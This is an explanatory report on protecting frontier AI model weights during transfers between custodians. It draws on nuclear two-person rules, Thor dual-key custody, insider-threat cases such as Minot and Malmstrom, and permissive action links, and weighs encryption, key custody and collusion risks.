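# Two-person rules and dual-key custody for AI model weights during transfers

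## Model weights, keys and what happens in a transfer

A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a protected object or to act on it alone. Under dual-key custody, two separate organisations or states must both act before anyone can use the object. Both practices developed around nuclear weapons. The question is whether they can also protect the weights of a frontier AI model during a transfer. A transfer is the whole passage of the weights from one custodian to another, for instance from the company that trained the model to a government facility. A custodian is whoever is responsible for holding the weights or a key to them.

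### Weights and file sizes

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored on disk as ordinary files and, together with the code that runs them, make up the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief would want these files above all else because stealing them avoids the data, research and large amount of computing needed to train a leading model. The report cites cost estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

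The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. Many safeguards are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and whoever holds the weights can remove those safeguards and redistribute the result. So a single readable (unencrypted) copy is enough for the developer to lose control of the model, and nobody can recall that copy.

The size of the file depends on the number of weights and how many bytes each one takes. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Some models of this size are public, such as the one with a trillion parameters (the usual technical word for weights) listed in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*. Developers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. The larger Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 TB, or a little over half a byte per weight, according to Willison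 (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. RAND advised defenders to assume that a thief would accept half a byte per weight, and to leave a wide margin by treating a model as no more than a tenth of its actual size. A 2 TB model would then count as at most 200 gigabytes (GB).

Weights of this size fit easily on a single drive. According to TechRadar's *Kioxia unveils 246TB SSD behemoth*, mainstream consumer drives hold up to 8 TB, enough for four copies of a 2 TB model. The 245 TB drive in Micron's *Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives* (2026) could hold more than 120. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice or prevent. That is probably true over a monitored network connection, but size is little protection against someone who has a drive and a reason to be in the room.

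### Encryption and the data key

Encryption scrambles the file into ciphertext, which only someone with the key can turn back into the original. AES-256, a widely used standard, uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key however large the file is. Anyone can hold the 2 TB of ciphertext without being able to read it, so only the key has to be guarded, and it is short enough to fit on one line of paper. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a paper on running models inside protected hardware, argues that the model stays confidential because an adversary can easily get the encrypted model but cannot get the key.

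Large systems usually add a second key. The procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* runs as follows:

1. The sender generates a data key locally and encrypts the file with it.
2. A central key service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key that never leaves the service.
3. The sender stores the wrapped data key beside the ciphertext.
4. To read the file, a user asks the service to unwrap the data key, then decrypts the file with it.

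The service gives its owner one place to check and refuse requests. In a transfer, the sender can have the data key wrapped with a key that only the recipient controls, so the courier can't read what they carry. Whoever chooses the wrapping key therefore decides who can decrypt the shipment. A custodian can also split a key into shares and give them to different people, so that none of them can read the file alone.

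A key is easier to guard than a full set of weights because it is small, but that also makes it easier to leak. Computers give off faint signals through their power use and radio emissions. RAND noted that many experts think these signals are far too slow to carry out a full set of weights. They can carry out a key, however, and RAND cited researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. Egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, can also make stealing the weights impractically slow without preventing the theft of a key. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 2 TB would take about 570 years to leave, while a 32-byte key would take less than a third of a second.

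Encryption stops protecting the weights once someone runs the model. The processor has to compute with the weights themselves, so ordinary software first decrypts them into the machine's memory, where the machine's administrators may be able to read them. Secure enclaves are hardware-isolated parts of a processor designed to prevent this by keeping out even the machine's operator. Before releasing the decryption key, a key service can require attestation, which is signed evidence of which chip and software are running.

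### The stages of a transfer

A transfer starts with export, when someone at the source reads the full weights out of storage and prepares a package. The engineers who can do this are the first people able to take a copy. RAND recommended that any organisation seeking protection against its own staff give at most 20 people the ability to copy the weights, and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. RAND's highest security level also allows no more than 50 GB a month out of the isolated network, a rate at which 2 TB of weights would take 40 months to export. A transfer therefore needs an exception to the limit, and an engineer allowed to make one package under that exception is well placed to make a second, unauthorised one.

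Encryption comes next. The operator of the encrypting machine has access to both the readable weights and the data key, and could steal the weights by copying them before encryption, or by recording the 32-byte key and taking the ciphertext in transit. The operator could also wrap the data key for the wrong recipient, which requires no copying at this stage.

The weights then travel over a network or on drives carried by a courier. Couriers, network operators and eavesdroppers can all copy the data in transit, though they get only ciphertext if the sender has encrypted it properly. But if the key leaks five years later, anyone who kept a copy can decrypt it. People also sometimes skip encryption. RAND recalled that in 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street with the airport's confidential security plans on it.

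On receipt, the destination's staff check the package and move it to their own storage. They too hold only ciphertext, though they may make backups, which adds to the number of copies to track. Once the weights are to be decrypted, whoever controls the recipient's key can authorise a readable copy, and the operator of the decrypting machine can take one. The source's rules about who may copy the weights no longer have practical force, so control over copying depends on the recipient's rules.

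Loading puts the weights into the memory of the processors that will run the model. Administrators of those machines, and anyone else who manages to run code on them, could copy the weights. RAND mentioned a flaw in graphics processors, disclosed in January 2024, that let one program read another's memory, possibly including weights. It also said that many popular tools for debugging and studying models give users full access to the weights, so some researchers at the destination may routinely have a readable copy.

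After a transfer, the source still has its own copy. A company that goes on selling the model will keep that copy, which doubles the number of places to guard. A company that promises to delete it has to find every backup, every file left over from training and every drive used for packing; RAND pointed to several firms that threw away disks without properly destroying the data. The recipient cannot tell from the files it received whether the deletion was complete. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, providers must guard a model against unauthorised copying, including by insiders, until they either release it publicly or securely delete it, so handing a copy to a new custodian does not end the duty.

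The readable copies of the weights are therefore at the two ends of the transfer. Encryption mainly protects the weights in transit, where the shipment looks most exposed. Guarding against the people who pack and unpack the shipment is harder.

### Four threats

An insider who secretly copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. This makes the public record hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The two statements may differ only over whether a leak counts as a theft. Neither is much evidence of how often copying goes unnoticed. Companies still have reason to worry about their own staff. DiMolfetta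 and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI led researchers to call for tighter controls on employee access to sensitive information.

An insider can divert a transfer by sending the drives to another address or by having the data key wrapped for another recipient. Diversion is usually easier to detect than secret copying because something fails to arrive, or arrives and will not open. A careful thief can avoid these signs by copying the package and then sending it on. If the package is properly encrypted, the thief gains nothing without the key, so diversion is dangerous when the insider can also influence the choice of key.

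An official who seizes the weights without authority openly uses rank or force against the people in the room. RAND cited Myanmar as a precedent. On the day of the 2021 coup, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A two-person rule adds little protection against this kind of seizure, because soldiers can threaten two employees about as easily as one.

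A government that uses the law to obtain model weights works through the custodian's own procedures. It serves an order, the company's lawyers accept it, and the staff who approve the copy follow their employer's instructions. RAND classified this as "organizationally approved access" and gave the example of Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic under court authorisation. Whether such an order is a threat or ordinary law enforcement depends on who issues it and why, and people will disagree. It matters for custody design because everyone whose consent the system requires may be under the same legal duty to give it.

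### Insiders among the other routes

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, based on interviews with 32 experts and on past attacks. Twenty fall into five broadly digital categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, bypassing it, and attacks specific to AI. Three involve unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping, and three involve suppliers. Seven are physical, with armed break-in and military takeover at the extreme. Only five fall under what RAND called human intelligence: bribes and cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, leverage over the organisation, and access that the organisation approves.

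The figure of five out of 38 methods understates the risk from insiders, because it doesn't measure how often each method is used and, as RAND noted, insider threats also run through many of the other categories. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal but broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The list dates from mid-2024, and RAND assumed that capable states had methods missing from it. It still shows that two-person rules have limits, since an attacker who gets in through an unknown software flaw doesn't need anyone's approval.

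RAND used the list to define five security levels, each based on the attacker that a system should withstand. For the upper levels, it also called for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | No set number |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | No set number |
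| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

The security levels address insiders only from SL3, so a company can fully meet SL2 with no particular defence against its own engineers. Developers have since drawn on the RAND report, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose planned security measures follow RAND's recommendations. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights against insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public commitment.

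RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. In a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo wanted the government to help build such facilities, and thought agencies might apply the new defences after receiving systems from AI companies. That handover would be a transfer of the kind described above.

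Transferring weights to a government facility would also test RAND's framework where it is weakest. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign state that steals in secret, though RAND warned that companies would find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. In such a transfer, the state is the recipient and may also be the party that seizes the weights or compels their release. Requiring a colleague to be present, or a second organisation to supply its key, adds another decision before anyone can get the weights. Which of the four threats does that remove: the secret copy, the diverted shipment, the unauthorised seizure or the lawful order?

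## Since the 1950s: two-person rules and two-nation nuclear keys

Nuclear custodians have used two practices to guard against misuse by people they trust. The two-person rule addresses the risk that a technician or officer might tamper with a weapon while nobody is watching. In the late 1950s, the United States and some of its NATO partners used dual-key custody to try to prevent an ally from using a weapon without its owner's consent. Both practices have long records that include some embarrassing failures.

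### Two people, each able to catch the other

The current American rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), amended in 2022. ("Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons.) The stated aim of the two-person rule is to "minimize and detect" opportunities for a lone individual to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The 2013 instruction, which appears in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, had the stronger aim of ensuring that a lone individual "cannot perform" such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, since a colleague in the room makes tampering riskier and may notice it, but can't make it impossible.

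Each member of a two-person team needs the commander's authorisation. Members must pass a reliability programme that screens people and continues to monitor them, complete training, know the task's safety and security requirements, and be assigned to the job. They must also be able to "promptly detect" an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. A guard who can't tell a correct maintenance step from a wrong one adds little protection by watching a technician. Similarly, a security officer watching an engineer copy model weights would add little protection unless the officer could read the commands the engineer typed.

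The Air Force applies the rule through no-lone zones, areas where nobody may be alone. Signs mark the zones only on the inside, so that outsiders can't use them to find the weapons. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not they touched anything. This makes lapses easier to report, because airmen don't have to accuse a colleague of a crime. A team member may use a lavatory inside the zone alone, provided the room gives no access to the weapon and the others know where the person is. Emergencies also justify departing from the rule, but war exercises don't count as emergencies.

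The rules restrict who can form a pair. Two people with only interim certification cannot be paired, and the guard who controls entry to a zone cannot serve as the second person for someone already inside it. A visitor without the right certification needs two escorts who would recognise a wrong act. The Air Force also keeps holders of "Sigma 14" access, which covers ways of defeating a weapon's own controls, off any team that could reach a weapon. An AI company would probably find this restriction hard to copy, because the engineers who know how to get around its access controls are often the ones who run them.

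Locks and seals extend the rule to places where two people can't stand watch all the time. During some maintenance at missile sites, two combination locks secure the entrance, and no one may know both combinations. In one version of the procedure, the team also fits a numbered wire seal and confirms its number with someone off site, both when sealing the door and when breaking the seal. Nobody may keep spare seals at the site. These precautions matter because seals are weak on their own. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of 120 types of seal in which testers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections detecting it.

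The Air Force is stricter about secret codes than about most hardware. Seals that reveal tampering can protect many components in storage, but they cannot replace two-person control of a device that has carried an operational code that cannot be overwritten. If the Air Force has no procedure for clearing such a device, two-person control generally lasts until new codes have replaced every code in it. This is probably because a broken seal reveals a theft only after the thief has the code. Model weights are closer to codes than to hardware in this respect, but replacing them does not stop stolen copies from working, as it does with codes.

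The rule also applies while the weapons are being transported. Couriers must check that the base where they land enforces the rule and marks out a no-lone zone around the aircraft.

### Four officers for a missile launch

The launch procedure for Minuteman, an American nuclear missile based in underground silos, requires two people to be present and both to act. The National Park Service describes how it worked at Delta One, a launch control centre in South Dakota. When a coded message came over the speaker, the two officers on duty checked that it was authentic. They then opened a small red safe holding two launch keys, and each officer put one into their own console. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to turn both keys within the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

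For the missiles to launch promptly, a crew in a second launch control centre must also turn its keys. Two officers who share a locked room for a whole shift could collude, or an intruder could overpower them both. The second crew is miles away behind its own door, so the same thing has probably not happened there. The keys are an early physical form of dual authorisation, in which a system carries out a command only after two authorised people approve it. Some AI companies now build dual authorisation into software.

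The two-person rule does not apply to the American president, who can order a launch alone. The crews check that the order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. Four officers turning keys can therefore stop a rogue colleague, but the system gives them no role in stopping the president.

### The Thor missiles in Britain

Dual-key custody gives a second government a physical part in the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Under NATO's version, the United States kept the nuclear warhead or bomb, and the host country kept the missile or aircraft that would carry it. The Thor missile, with a range of 1,500 miles, is the best documented case. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) traces its history from government archives and interviews with Royal Air Force (RAF) officers.

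Britain and the United States signed the Thor missile agreement on 22 February 1958, after 18 months of talks. It required both governments to agree to any launch. The British government was facing criticism in Parliament over American nuclear operations in Britain, and during the talks it asked for a clause on some of the missiles that "would at least appear" to give it physical control. By April 1960 there were 60 Thors at bases in eastern England and the Midlands.

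| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What it held | The missile | The 1.44-megaton warhead |
| Who was on site | RAF launch crews | A US custodial officer |
| What its key did | Started the launch sequence | Armed the warhead |
| Route of its orders | Air Ministry, then RAF Bomber Command | Strategic Air Command, then its 7th Air Division |

Each key gave its holder a veto over a nuclear strike, since the British key was needed to launch the missile and the American key to arm its warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment with the first RAF squadron also looked after the warheads, received the American release orders, ran the American communications and trained the British. Newspapers in London and Paris printed a picture of an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, beside a picture of the switch they fitted, which was marked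 "War" and "Peace". According to Time, the pictures were meant to reassure the public.

The original plan offered much stronger protection than the keys. The Americans would store the warheads away from the missiles and bring them out only in a crisis. Bringing them out would have taken 57 hours from a central store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours from stores at the main bases. With the warheads already fitted, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, which would have made a Thor without its warhead nearly useless. In May 1960 the two sides decided to fit the warheads permanently.

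A memorandum to Secretary of State Christian Herter pointed out that, under this arrangement, the United States' only real remaining control would be possession of one of the firing keys. If that counted as exclusive American custody of the warhead, then Britain, which held the other key, could claim exclusive custody too. Previously, an ally acting alone would have had to break into a guarded store and move a warhead by road, which would have taken time and attracted attention. Afterwards, the ally had the whole weapon and needed only to bypass a switch. Custody of encrypted weights changes in the same way when a custodian who has held only ciphertext receives the data key and loads the model.

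The switch had faults as well. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. Although each country held a key, the British had more control because they had more people at the site. Twigge and Scott conclude that British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles in a crisis, but that the Americans could hardly have overridden the British veto, since only one American serviceman took part in each launch.

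Dual keys made secret preparation harder. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. He could not have done so without the American 7th Air Division noticing and telling its headquarters. However, the available records show no sign that senior officials in Washington learned of it. A second custodian on site can notice preparations without the news reaching anyone with the authority to object.

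### Jupiters, and who gets a veto

The United States sent a similar missile, the Jupiter, to Italy (30 missiles) and Turkey (15). These came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, whereas Thor was a bilateral arrangement. On 28 October 1962, when the Turkish Jupiters were central to the Cuban missile crisis, the British prime minister's private secretary had to ask the White House whether Turks or Americans manned them. President Kennedy feared that someone in Turkey might fire a missile without permission, so he had the American commander there instructed to destroy the missiles rather than let that happen.

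An ally's key covered only the weapons it shared with the United States and gave the ally no say over the rest of NATO's arsenal. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of NATO's debates about using nuclear weapons, Washington was willing to consult its allies when time allowed but would not give any of them a general veto. If all 15 members had shared control over firing the weapons, each could also have blocked their use. Britain's position was special because of a standing understanding that the president and prime minister would speak personally before American nuclear weapons were used from British bases.

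In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed a compromise for a planned NATO missile force, under which five members would decide in wartime by majority vote. Any three could then have authorised a launch even if the group's two nuclear powers, the United States and Britain, objected, which no owner of the warheads was likely to accept. A custodian choosing how many approvals to require faces the same trade-off, because a high number lets one absent or unwilling party block everything, while the others can overrule the owner if the number is low.

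### What the inspectors saw in 1960

The weakness of the arrangement was plainer with allied aircraft than with the missiles. In 1960 inspectors from the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons, toured American weapons in Europe. In Germany and Turkey they found allied aircraft on runways, loaded with American nuclear weapons that were ready to use, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

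When one of the party asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory who was with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb. Agnew's advice was sound because killing the pilot would still have left the host's forces with a working weapon and another pilot.

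The inspectors judged American control inadequate and possibly illegal. A nuclear strike formally required a decision from each country, but the American decision depended on whether a teenage sentry would open fire on an ally within a few seconds. A second key provides control only if the object stays useless without it, even when the other party has sole possession of the object and time to work on it. The sentry's carbine did not meet that condition at all, and the Thor keyway probably didn't either, given enough time and a determined crew.

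Kennedy wondered whether the control of American weapons assigned to NATO allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser stopped sending more weapons to allies until there were plans to install permissive action links (PALs), coded locks built into the weapons. Many American weapons still lacked PALs when Greece and Turkey clashed in 1974.

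American units still hold bombs at allied bases for allied aircraft to carry. The U.S. Air Force allows foreign nationals to serve on two-person teams there if the host country screens them to an equivalent standard. When an allied pilot alone vouches for who may enter the area around the weapon, an American custodian must stay there until an authorised release. The allies' aircraft and procedures must also meet American nuclear safety criteria.

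### Six warheads in Louisiana

The best-known failure of American nuclear custody in recent decades was a loading error that involved neither a thief nor an ally. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were supposed to load cruise missiles without nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. They attached two pylons of six missiles each, and the missiles on one pylon carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Barksdale the next day. The six warheads spent close to 36 hours on the ground at the two bases without the proper nuclear security, until an airman at Barksdale noticed them.

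Several checks should have caught the mistake. Minot had once used orange cones and multiple placards to tell nuclear missiles from the rest, but by 2007 the only marker was a letter-sized sheet of paper on the pylon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The crew did not properly verify what was on the missiles, and the four groups that were supposed to check the payload before take-off also failed to follow procedures. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2007), a panel that advises the Pentagon, made 16 recommendations. Its chairman, retired General Larry Welch, later told senators that inspections of nuclear units had become too narrow to show whether the units were ready, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reported.

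A rule against being alone does little in a case like this, because missiles are loaded by a crew, and everyone in this one believed the same wrong thing. Suppose each of four checks would miss an error one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all four will miss it only once in 10,000 times. But if there is a 5% chance that the whole base has stopped doing the checks properly, the chance of missing the error is at least 5%, and adding a fifth or sixth check by the same base would hardly reduce it.

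Someone at the receiving end, who did not share the assumptions of the crew at Minot, finally caught the error. This is a reason to have the recipient of model weights independently verify them against a description not written by the people who packaged them. The recipient should do this immediately, since 36 hours is ample time to copy a file.

### When both people agree to break the rules

A two-person rule assumes that the two people will not conspire. Bunn and Sagan describe a survey of nuclear security experts that covered most of the countries with highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the materials for nuclear weapons. Most of the experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998, a group at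 one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

Attackers can also defeat a two-person rule by coercing both people. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both men to help. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part in the crime, but a court acquitted him.) The rule made the gang coerce two families instead of one, but it did not prevent the robbery.

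In January 2014 the Air Force announced that it had suspended 34 Minuteman launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana over cheating on a monthly proficiency test. Some had shared answers, partly by text message, and others had known and kept quiet. Within weeks, more than 90 officers were under suspicion. The Air Force had screened these officers for reliability, and their job was to sit in pairs and check each other. Investigators discovered the cheating during an unrelated drug inquiry, not through a report from the colleagues who knew.

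The exam cheating shows that peers can tolerate a breach for some time when they all face the same pressure, in this instance from commanders who treated perfect scores as the route to promotion. Most of those who helped a friend with an exam would surely have refused to help one misuse a missile. Bunn and Sagan found a similar tolerance of cheating among the guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target, and the guard company collected $2.2 million in bonuses over a period when it was rated "outstanding". Two engineers at an AI company would face similar pressure if they could approve each other's requests to copy weights and both had the same deadline.

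### Whether more guards mean more security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding security forces can make a nuclear site less secure. He was responding to calls for more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan gave three reasons. An extra guard may create a common-mode error, a fault that makes all the defences fail together, most obviously if the guard works for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because each expects the others to cover. And the organisation may overcompensate by taking bigger risks because it feels safer.

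Matthew Bunn replied in the same journal. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but questioned how strongly. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried a multiplier instead, so that each newcomer leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If the force fails only when every guard fails, these assumptions give the following chances of success:

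| Number of guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

None of these figures comes from measurements, and Bunn noted that no public data existed to settle which curve is right. The second guard improves security in every column, including Sagan's, but Sagan's assumptions cast doubt on how much it adds. Two guards who each caught 75% of problems independently would together catch about 94%, but with shirking the figure is 84%.

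Later work has not resolved the dispute. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking. Sagan told a panel at Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC, 2017) that his exchange with Bunn had made both men realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

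Bunn noted that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, because a very small one may not have enough people to pair up for every critical task. Russia's nuclear weapons guards, he added, work under a three-person rule. Adding people who can each copy model weights alone makes theft more likely, but requiring a second person's agreement makes it less likely. Suppose that one person in 100 would steal the weights given the chance, and that 20 people, the maximum that RAND recommended, can copy them. If each can act alone, there is an 18% chance that the group contains at least one thief. If every copy needs two people, a theft requires at least two thieves, and the chance that the group contains them falls to about 1.7%.

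That second figure assumes that thieves turn up independently and do not recruit each other. Rotating partners is a common defense against recruitment, because people who rarely work together have less time to build the trust a conspiracy needs. But rotation also gives two existing thieves more chances to be paired. Two thieves among the 20 have about a 5% chance of being partners if pairs are fixed, but roughly an 80% chance of working together at least once in 30 days if pairs are redrawn at random each day, and one shift may be enough to copy a file. Rotation works better for a single planned transfer, because a draw just before the work starts gives the two thieves a single one-in-19 chance of being paired. It would not have helped much at Malmstrom, where almost any new partner would have come from the same squadrons and faced the same tests.

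Independence within the pair is therefore more important than changing partners. The Air Force's ban on pairing two interim-certified people provides a little of this independence, and the second Minuteman crew provides more. The Thor officers had more still, because they answered to different governments and received their orders through separate channels. In a transfer of model weights, the closest equivalent would be one engineer from the source and one from the recipient, each reporting to a different employer and able to read every command. They would be unlikely to share bad habits or depend on the same managers for promotion. A thief would have to corrupt people in two organisations, but a lawful order binding both employers could still defeat the arrangement.

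## Since 1962: coded locks inside nuclear weapons

The two-person rule and the dual key depend on people at the site noticing a wrong act and refusing to go along with it. A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that Kennedy wanted inside weapons sent to allies, can keep the weapon locked even if those people flee, give in or join the other side. American designers proposed it soon after the 1960 inspection of weapons in Europe, but the armed forces took well over a decade to adopt it.

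### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160. It committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had sent or planned to send to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Kennedy also ordered the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then responsible for developing and producing American nuclear weapons, to urgently research more capable locks.

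The order appears in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) with the memorandum behind it, by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a lone psychotic from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat.
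4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seizes it by force.

Wiesner judged that existing measures already addressed, at least partly, the risk of a lone psychotic. He thought the locks then available would also deter troops from misusing the weapons they held, and he left the legal question to others. He had no complete solution to seizure, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed one.

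Kennedy had five programmes to choose from. The smallest, at $2.9 million, would have put locks on the Jupiter missiles and on the bombs of allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose one that cost $23.4 million and was due to finish in August 1964. Locking only the weapons assigned to allies, including Britain, would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half the money went on weapons assigned to American forces. Kennedy evidently wanted the locks to guard against misuse by American forces as well as by foreign pilots.

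Some people worried that a rushed lock would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the hardware was too simple to do much harm, and that headquarters could hold the code at any level of command. In an emergency it could even give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon, making the weapon as ready as it had been without a lock. This reassured the people who might have to use the weapons, but it also meant that one message could undo most of the protection, because the lock can't stop a custodian who has the code, or anyone who can threaten that custodian.

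General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the two laboratories working on the locks. Taylor (1962) reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* that Sandia, the engineering laboratory in New Mexico, had a simple combination lock almost ready for the Jupiters. It would delay an intruder for only two to four hours if he could take a warhead apart. The Livermore laboratory in California was working on a lock that would also resist tampering, but it would take several years and would not fit existing weapons. Taylor noted that the scientists were setting their own objectives, since nobody had told them how well the locks had to perform or who in the chain of command would hold the code.

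### How the lock blocks a weapon

Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos scientist who told the sentry to shoot the bomb, had set out a basic design in a 1961 memo. A small decoder sits in a part of the weapon that is hard to reach, and a cable connects it to a socket near an access door. The decoder controls a switch in the circuits that arm the weapon, and no current can flow through them while the switch is open. To unlock the weapon, a custodian plugs a control box into the socket and enters the code. If the code is right, the decoder closes the switch. Custodians can reset the decoder to accept a different code.

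An implosion bomb fires its detonators with a burst of current from capacitors. Arming the bomb charges the capacitors, and Agnew's switch prevents that charging. A lock between the capacitors and the detonators would have needed many more switches, since one early bomb had 92 detonation points. The capacitors could also have been fully charged while the bomb was locked, making it dangerous to store or move.

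The lock's main protection was its position, because a thief would have to take the bomb apart to reach the decoder and then put it back together. Designers also disguised the switch so its function was unclear to anyone without the manual. A competent team with enough time could still get past both precautions.

Open sources describe these types of lock:

| Type | Code | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
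| Mechanical lock | Three digits, later four | Blocked a circuit or the space for a firing part; two people could each hold half of the four-digit code |
| CAT A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles, opened with a portable device |
| CAT B | Similar to CAT A | Used on bombs; crews could operate it from the cockpit, and later versions limited the number of tries |
| CAT C | Six digits | Disabled the bomb after too many wrong codes |
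| CAT D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, including some for training and some for disabling the weapon |
| CAT F | Twelve digits | Similar to CAT D, with a longer code |

The sources conflict in places. Some give CAT A five digits, and CAT C may only have been a later version of CAT B.

A code's full length protects it only against a thief who knows none of the digits. At ten seconds a try, someone could try all 1,000 settings of a three-digit lock in under three hours. The 10,000 settings of a four-digit lock would take up to 28 hours. But a custodian who held two of the four digits would have only 100 combinations to try, which would take at most 17 minutes. Splitting a code in half therefore gives each holder a big head start. Limiting the number of tries helps against both the thief and the custodian. With ten tries at a six-digit code, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of opening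 the lock, and a custodian with half the code has one in 100.

How the later locks check a code is still secret, but the available evidence suggests that they use switches that block the arming current, behind a tamper-resistant barrier. One popular guess is that the code instead decrypts timing data that the weapon needs to fire its explosives correctly. A thief who cut out such a lock would still lack the data, much as someone with encrypted model weights but no key can't read the weights. However, the explosives in a traditional implosion bomb must all go off within about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of each other, which leaves little timing information to hide.

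### Making a bypass ruin the weapon

An attacker can defeat a lock by working out the code or by wiring around the lock. Sandia tested the first method on its own designs. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history, recounts that the first PAL switch was so noisy that its designers worried the sound would reveal the code. The National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied with that result, and after some experiments he found a way to pick it.

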